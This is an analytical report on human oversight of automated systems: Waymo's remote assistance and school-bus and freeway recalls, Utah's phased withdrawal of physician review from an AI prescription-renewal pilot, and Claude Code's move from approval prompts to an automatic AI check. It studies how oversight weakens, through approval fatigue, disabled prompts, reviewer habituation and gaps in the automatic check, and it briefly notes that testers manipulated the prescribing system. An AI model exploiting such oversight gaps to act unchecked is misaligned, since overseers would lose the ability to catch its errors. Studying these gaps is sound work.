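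Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three later fatal crashes in partly redacted federal records. A record that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that NTSB investigators confirmed the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in one fatal case. A driver's power to take over can therefore also cause harm.

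Better attention monitoring would help with drivers who look at their phones or fall asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that this problem led a member of Congress to press NHTSA for action in September. Monitoring may not be enough in the nine crashes under investigation. NHTSA suspects that those drivers may not have known that the software had lost its ability to detect hazards, or that they had to intervene. Attentive drivers can see fog or glare, but they cannot see how badly it affects the software unless the car detects the problem and warns them.

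## Waymo: driverless cars and their remote helpers

Waymo runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel in 15 American cities. It began as a Google project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, yet they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. A car that is unsure what to do can send a question to a remote worker. In January 2026, one car stopped correctly for a school bus, received a wrong answer from a remote worker and drove past the bus.

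### Why Google gave up on the driver

In 2012 Google lent some employees prototype cars that could drive themselves on freeways. They had promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them, but they soon stopped paying attention. Google's monthly report for October 2015 describes one employee who turned around, while the car was going 65 mph, to look for his laptop in the back seat. Google concluded that people trust such a car as soon as they see it work, and then struggle to take over at short notice. It dropped the design that handed control back to a driver and set out to build a car that would never need a driver.

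An informal trial among a company's own staff is weak evidence, but its results are consistent with the experiments on complacency. The Uber test driver in Tempe behaved similarly more than five years later.

Waymo classes its system as Level 4 in the SAE standard. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 system does all the driving within certain areas or conditions. It must also manage its own failures and come to a safe stop, instead of relying on a human to take over. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that this requires several kinds of sensor, not just cameras.

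Waymo employs remote assistants who give its cars information or advice while the software keeps driving. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company uses them when a car cannot determine how to handle a situation.

Remote assistance avoids much of what makes supervision hard. Nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours, because each question directs the assistant to a particular problem. But the car sends a question only when its software has recognised a problem, so the assistant won't be asked about mistakes the software makes with high confidence. The assistant may also have seen little of what led up to the question, and so lack the up-to-date understanding of the situation that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

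### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
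| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. For all injury crashes, the figures are about 183 and 1,024. Because 3 is a small number, chance alone means the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a very large improvement.

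The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 instead of 169). Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include crashes in which other drivers hit the back of its cars.

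To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in each area. They included only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. The data on Waymo's own crashes come from reports that federal regulators require, which cover even minor damage.

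By a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

Independent evidence also comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Waymo's own figures, which cover more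 miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say the data are limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance and because the worst crashes are rare. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so 271 million miles is too few to compare death rates with any precision. The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo with that average shows what happens when its cars replace ordinary traffic, but the average is a lower standard than a careful driver would set.

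The record also mixes many versions of the software. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that miles driven safely on an earlier version may not predict how a later one behaves. The school-bus incidents support his concern, because Waymo traced many of them to a software update.

Two other gaps in the crash figures matter more for the choice between human and built-in safeguards. The figures leave out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash, such as when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. They also measure the cars and their remote assistants together, so they cannot show how safe the cars would be without help.

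### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them. It was daylight and clear. The bus was in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

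An empty Waymo was coming the other way, in the left eastbound lane. The NTSB's preliminary account of what followed relies on video. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

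The software had detected its own uncertainty and correctly stopped, which was the most important thing to do. The human's answer removed that caution. The earlier formula for remaining harm does not count errors of this kind.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No" or what caused the incident. The prompt asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could be an answer to either question. The assistant might also have had an unclear view of the scene. Whatever the reason, the car had strong evidence of its own, and a better design could have weighed the assistant's answer against it.

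Suppose the software estimates a probability $p$ that the signals are active. Let $m$ be the chance that an assistant wrongly answers "No" when they are active, and $c$ the chance of a correct "No" when they are not. If the assistant's errors are independent of the software's, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{No}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)\,c}$$

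If the car is 90% sure that driving on is unsafe, and an assistant who is right 95% of the time says it is safe, the chance that it is unsafe is still about 32%. Driving on would be reckless, even though the assistant is more reliable than the car. If the car had started at 50%, the chance would be 5%. Waymo has not published the car's estimate, so these numbers only illustrate why the same answer should carry different weight in different situations.

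Leaving too early is also a worse mistake than waiting too long, because the car may hit a child rather than delay some traffic. Waymo could therefore require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car still until its own sensors detect that the stop arms have folded back. But a car that can override its remote assistants may stay stuck when its sensors are wrong, which is the problem remote assistance exists to solve.

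### The Senate inquiry into remote assistance

Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies, including Tesla and Zoox, about their remote assistants. School Bus Fleet reports that all seven refused to say how often these assistants intervene. Waymo was the only one that used assistants overseas, and a substantial share of its assistants had no US driver's licence. The delay between car and assistant varied widely across the companies, and each company decided for itself how much delay was unsafe. Markey wants federal regulation of remote assistance.

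Location and licences alone do not explain the Austin case, since that assistant worked in Michigan. The missing figure for how often staff intervene matters more. If cars sent one question every 1,000 miles, assistants would have answered about 271,000 questions over Waymo's recorded distance, and a 1% error rate would mean about 2,700 wrong answers. At one question every 100,000 miles, there would be about 27 wrong answers. Neither question rate comes from Waymo. Without the real rate and a measure of how often answers are wrong, outsiders cannot tell whether wrong answers like the one in Austin are unusual, or common but rarely consequential.

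Markey's conclusion that human workers still play a critical role is fair. Waymo's use of remote staff does not undermine its crash record, because passengers and pedestrians benefit from a safe service whoever contributes to it. But the use of remote staff does make the record weaker evidence that built-in competence is enough without people.

People also have to deal with cars that stop and cannot continue. During a power cut in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. School Bus Fleet counts at least six similar cases in which emergency workers had to step in. A stop that protects the passenger may endanger someone waiting for an ambulance, so whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops. A power cut is also hard for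 remote assistance to handle, because many cars may need help at once.

### The car's own mistakes with school buses

Most of what investigators have published about Waymo and school buses concerns the software. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus that was letting students off. The agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

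Waymo filed a recall in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing.

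Both rules are sensible on their own. A car should not block a bus that is ready to leave, and it should not pass one that is loading children. The software had both rules but gave priority to the wrong one, and a change to its predictions exposed the mistake. Knowing a field includes knowing which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and engineers can easily miss such a conflict if they test each rule separately.

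Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It argued that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability reduces the danger, but the law makes drivers stop partly because a child may step out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor has a clear view.

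A few weeks without a collision is limited evidence. If an event has not happened in $N$ miles, its rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ per mile, at 95% confidence. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update. The faulty behaviour could therefore cause a collision as often as once in about 5 million miles, on average, even though none was seen in that time.

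The January incident in Austin happened almost two months after the update. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

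That does not show that the update made no difference. The period before it lasted about two months and the period after it almost a year, so most incidents could fall in the second period even if they had become rarer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden in the public filing, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. Some of the later incidents may also have had causes other than the software, as in January, when the car stopped and a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a citation requires a witness or a camera. Koopman thinks most early reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles.

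Human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses about 39.3 million times a year, according to a survey cited by School Bus Fleet. Koopman nevertheless estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that Waymo's record with school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo maintains that its cars were already better. Settling the question would require comparing illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets. Illegal passes per mile would be a poor substitute, since most miles include no school bus.

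### Closed lanes and police signals

The same sequence of error, fix and further error occurred on freeways. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume on 25 June. It also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered such a zone.

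Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In those three, the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic across a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

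California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo replied that the incidents near a construction site caused no injuries or collisions. The company then took its cars off freeways in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year Waymo had halted freeway rides in California.

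Waymo filed two more recalls later in November. One covers closed freeway lanes. The other covers intersections where a police officer directs traffic, because a car could stop for the officer's hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on NHTSA's recall record, gives 4,488 vehicles for the hand-signal recall, and Rivers gives the same number for both recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but according to the federal filing, that is the figure for the earlier construction-zone recall.

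| Recall | Vehicles | Error | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Leaves a stopped school bus too early | Software update | Further incidents; federal query in November 2026 |
| Decided June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a fix | Fix still in development |
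| November 2026 | 4,488 | Does not stay stopped for an officer's hand signal | Software update, before the recall | Too recent to judge |

Several of these failures began with a correct response. The cars stopped for the school bus and for the police officer, but did not reliably wait for the right signal to leave. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from a separate recall in May, describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. Better sensors alone would not correct such errors, because the software had detected the bus, the officer or the water and then taken the wrong action.

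Remote assistance could do little about a car that drove between the cones, because the software detected no problem and so didn't request help. An attentive driver would probably have noticed the mistake. But a person in the driver's seat might not stay attentive through months of uneventful rides, and Google's employees had stopped paying attention much sooner than that.

### When to take the cars off the road

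Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes when it asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply. According to Koopman, Waymo refused. He argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and that a company should not decide alone whether its cars keep driving while it looks for a fix.

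A reader who commented on Koopman's article made the opposing argument that if driverless cars prevent many deaths and injuries overall, it may be acceptable for them to do worse in a few rare situations. Waymo's figures for Austin give this argument some support. Its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 3.25 for human drivers, so if people drove 100,000 of those miles instead, there would be about 0.3 more injury crashes.

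The danger near school buses is harder to estimate. The upper limit above, one collision in about 5 million miles, is an average over all hours. If school travel times account for a tenth of the driving and all of the danger, the limit at those times is about 0.2 collisions per 100,000 miles. This is a worst case based on the faulty software, and the true figure is probably lower. But a collision with a child on foot is likely to be worse than an average injury crash, so Waymo's good overall record does not settle the matter as easily as it first appears to.

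Waymo also had options short of a full withdrawal. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to keep the cars away from buses. As far as he knows, it did neither. These measures would have reduced this risk while keeping most of the benefit of Waymo's driving, so its refusal is harder to defend than it seems from the comparison with human drivers.

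California's regulator took a similar middle course, removing freeways from the cars' operating domain but letting them continue on city streets. The crash record gave it little reason not to restrict freeway driving, because the human benchmark excludes freeways.

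## Prescription renewals in Utah: physician review withdrawn in stages

California let Waymo keep operating but reduced where its cars may drive. Utah is instead loosening its controls on a medical AI, with physicians checking every decision at first and then checking less as the system builds a record. In January 2026 the state began letting Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, use its AI to renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved such a programme. Utah has set out when the human in the loop can leave, more precisely than in all but a few deployments, which makes it possible to work out how much evidence the state will have by then.

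### What the system may renew

The rules come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Doctronic's AI may renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a medicine or change a treatment. The permitted list has about 190 drugs, including common ones for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma, depression and birth control, but no controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company also left out injectables.

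A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds patients' prescription histories. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, what side effects the patient has noticed and what else they take. It also asks about allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers satisfy clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy.

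The system must refer the patient to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's answers suggest a complication. It must also refer cases that fall outside the guidelines or exceed a preset level of complexity. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can also send it to a Doctronic physician. A language model also reviews every conversation.

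Referral is the system's safe state, and a better one than a robotaxi stopping in an intersection, but it is safe only if the patient gets an answer before the pills run out. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whom the AI does not clear can have a free video visit. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the original prescriber gets no alert about a renewal, although Doctronic sends the information to Surescripts, where connected clinics can find it.

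### How many cases before physicians step back

The agreement sets three phases:

| Phase | Patients | When physicians review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | All |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | All |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Afterwards | 5–10% each month |

Sources differ on whether the first number, 250, applies to each drug class. Medical Economics describes it as 250 decisions in each class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also applies it to each group of medicines. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't mention drug classes. That text is binding unless the state has amended it in writing.

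The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so a count per class would require at least 2,250 reviews before release instead of 250. It would also be a better test, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, and a system that handles allergy tablets well could still handle blood thinners badly.

Doctronic has moved through the phases slowly. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians still reviewed every order and that the company expected full automation soon. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. Low demand may explain this, or Doctronic may be using the stricter count in practice. Fierce Healthcare also reported that physicians check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to check every case.

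Utah has meanwhile added further pilots, including one for acne, as Stevens reported in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), the acne system may issue first prescriptions as well as renewals, but doctors must review every case.

### The first results

In May the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommended renewals and agreed with 91% of them. TechTarget reports that in the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and did not necessarily think the renewal was wrong. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In total, at least one physician found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

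Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, first physician wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician approves | 22 |
| AI refers the patient, physician agrees | 193 |
| AI refers the patient, physician thinks it overly cautious | 87 |

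The 97% figure favors the system because no second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had approved, so a second opinion could only raise it. If the second physicians had the same standards as the first and would have queried as many renewals overall, they would have objected to about 43 of those 655, and both physicians would have approved only about 85% of the AI's recommendations. The company could therefore report 97%, 91% or 85% approval from the same reviewers, depending on how it counts split decisions.

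The system appears to distinguish between cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. If it had recommended renewal for everyone, they would have agreed in about 74% of cases (the 655 they approved plus the 87 they thought it should not have referred). Its mistakes also lean towards caution. The state's AI office said it was in no hurry to reduce the unnecessary referrals, while Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Any such change would turn some referrals into renewals that physicians have not yet assessed.

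Nonalgorithmic summarises newer, less favourable data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most. That is hard to reconcile with a 72% approval rate unless many requests ended before the AI made a recommendation, for example because people gave up or asked for a drug that was not on the list. Both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the reviewed renewals, which is more than 2% if the reviewers saw only completed renewals.

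It is unclear how dangerous those 13 were. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team had found ways to manipulate the system, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

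### What a clean record can show

Suppose the physicians review 250 cases and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If serious errors occur independently at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

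This is the "rule of three", which also gave the limit on collisions near school buses. It gives an upper limit of 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.3% for the 1,000 in phase two. The true rate may be far lower, but the evidence at the end of phase one could not rule out a rate of 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

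The rule also assumes that the reviewers would recognise every serious error. If they notice only a share $c$, the limit becomes $3/(cn)$, so if they notice half, the error rate could be as high as 2.4% after phase one and 0.6% after phase two. There is much less evidence for any single drug. Twenty error-free renewals of one blood thinner would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%.

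Physician sampling in phase three adds little protection for individual patients. If 13 renewals had serious faults, physicians checking 5–10% of cases would expect to see about one, after the pharmacy had received it. Sampling can reveal that a system is getting worse if someone adds up the results, but it stops very few errors. Protection has to come from the AI's own referral rules, the automatic monitoring and the pharmacist.

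### What agreement with physicians proves

A high agreement rate can mean that the AI is good or that the reviewers are not checking carefully. The Doctronic physicians objected to 9% of the renewals and 31% of the referrals, so they were not approving everything without reading it. But experiments with planted errors have found that trained physicians often accept wrong advice, and the pilot's published figures include no comparable test. Doctronic could run one by inserting faulty renewals into the review queue.

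The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, or the AI did not ask the right question, the reviewer and the AI would be missing the same fact and would probably agree. Reading the transcript more carefully would not fix this correlated error. Some of the reviewers evidently sensed this, since they asked for laboratory results.

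Agreement also doesn't measure what happened to patients. Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes it learns of, but a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on an old dose may never connect this with a renewal. To find out, someone would have to follow Doctronic's patients and compare them with similar people who renewed through a clinic.

An agreement rate is also calculated as if the physician's answer were always correct, so even 100% agreement would show only that the AI matched the physician, not that it was better.

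### Would a physician make a better AI worse?

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors argued in *JAMA* that physicians who correct a superior AI will lower its performance. If this is right, keeping a physician in the loop is harmful once the AI is good enough. Two of the authors have investment interests, which is a reason to examine their evidence closely.

The logic is sound as far as it goes. Let $e$ be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the reviewer's catch rate, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

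$$\text{error rate after review} = e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

Review reduces the number of errors only if $ec > (1-e)w$, where $e$ is the AI's error rate, $c$ is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $w$ is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer can wrongly overturn up to 5.6% of the correct decisions before review adds more errors than it removes. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, that limit drops to about 1%. A reviewer whose $c$ and $w$ stay the same can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as the AI improves.

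Emanuel and co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. It did worse when the AI alone outperformed people, but tended to do better than either when people alone outperformed the AI. People with AI did better, on average, than people without it.

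That pattern fits the *JAMA* argument, but the meta-analysis is now mostly of historical interest. Its experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them tested anything like current language models, and they covered many tasks besides medicine. Newer systems may be so much better than their users that human corrections do more harm. They may also give better explanations, which could help people decide when to object or simply make wrong answers more persuasive.

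The more recent heart-sound trial also found that participants did worse than the AI while it was reliable, but they did better than it once it began to fail. Removing the reviewer because the AI currently performs better therefore also removes any protection the reviewer offered against a bad update later.

The Utah figures show where the argument is weakest. Assuming the second physician was right, the first physician needlessly questioned 43 good renewals for every 22 doubtful ones they rightly questioned, so the review added more errors than it prevented. But a needless question usually means a delay or a blood test for the patient, while a wrong renewal can cause a bleed or a dangerous heart rhythm. The review is worthwhile if preventing one wrong renewal matters more than avoiding about two needless questions. That could easily be true for a blood thinner but probably isn't for an allergy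 tablet. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it cannot show whether the review is worthwhile.

Another premise is that the AI is superior, which nobody has yet shown for renewals. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the clinicians reached the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases. Expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36% of the cases where the two differed. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

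### What the patient's record would add

Physicians' organisations want physicians to stay involved in prescription renewals. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that the pilot's system puts patients at risk (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*). The board had learned of the pilot only after the agreement was in place. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight.

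Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave the Associated Press a practical reason, speaking for himself. When he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed. A renewal is a chance to notice such changes. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports a related concern from the health-law scholar Michelle Mello, that patients who skip the visit also miss preventive care.

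This is a stronger argument for a visit than for the review in phase one, because a Doctronic physician who reads the AI's conversation does not examine the patient or take their blood pressure. Four researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, make the same point about the AI: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They found no public evidence that the system can read laboratory results or physicians' notes.

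The state considered whether to require those records. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that a full health record can contain things a list of dispensed drugs does not, such as failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. It also accepted that such information matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main use.

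Its case against a strict requirement is that ordinary care often falls short of it too. Covering doctors work through queues of renewals with limited review, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill from their own files. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude the people who most need another route. The memorandum also cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with not taking medicines as prescribed, though the state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot reduces the problem.

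The office chose a middle option, under which Doctronic would have to recommend that patients either share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and would note the reason if they refused. The office thought requiring patients to do one or the other would add only modest safety, because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

That reasoning conflicts with the end of the same memorandum, which proposes laboratory tests for several drugs that were on the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, Doctronic would ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting drugs before every renewal, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days. A physician would see the patient at around day 90 and review the case twice a year after that. Current laboratory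 values would have to be on file before any release. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list. Slides from the State of Utah later listed the removal of one drug and better requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

The three phases reduce physician review for every drug at once, according to how many patients the system has handled. These drug-specific rules would instead keep a physician involved where a mistake could do the most damage, and have that physician examine the patient and read a test result. Letting the system renew allergy tablets without a physician would then not justify letting it renew blood thinners without one.

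## Coding agents: approval prompts replaced by an automatic check

Utah plans to reduce physicians' review of prescription renewals once they have checked a set number of cases. The AI company Anthropic reduced users' review of its coding agent, Claude Code, because the company's tests suggested that users caught very little. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each command, but in August 2026 Anthropic made a second AI model the default reviewer.

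In the company's largest test, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automatic check stopped 89%. Independent researchers later found that the check misses far more when users have not said what the agent may change.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, which required a person to approve each command or file change. A long task can produce hundreds of these requests. Users developed the approval fatigue described earlier. They accepted 93% of requests when that account was written and 97% by August 2026.

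Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, which even careful users would have because most commands are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began with the approval prompts switched off. By June 2026, 5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had told it to run any command without asking, and another 43% had written rules that were almost as permissive. Without an automatic check, many of these users would realistically have had hardly any check on the agent's commands.

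Fatigue is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. A prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files, so even an attentive user may be unable to judge the command.

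Developers also seem to check an agent's code more closely than its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. That may be because heavy users approve more actions and hear about more incidents, but the result gives little support to the idea that knowing about incidents makes developers more careful.

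Code review may loosen with practice too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly assessed agents' proposed changes to open-source software. The approval rate rose from 28% in their earliest reviews to 42% in their latest, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would make the extra approvals reasonable, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

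### What passes and what the check reviews

Anthropic calls the new arrangement auto mode. It first offered auto mode to teams as an optional preview, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and has since extended the default to every plan.

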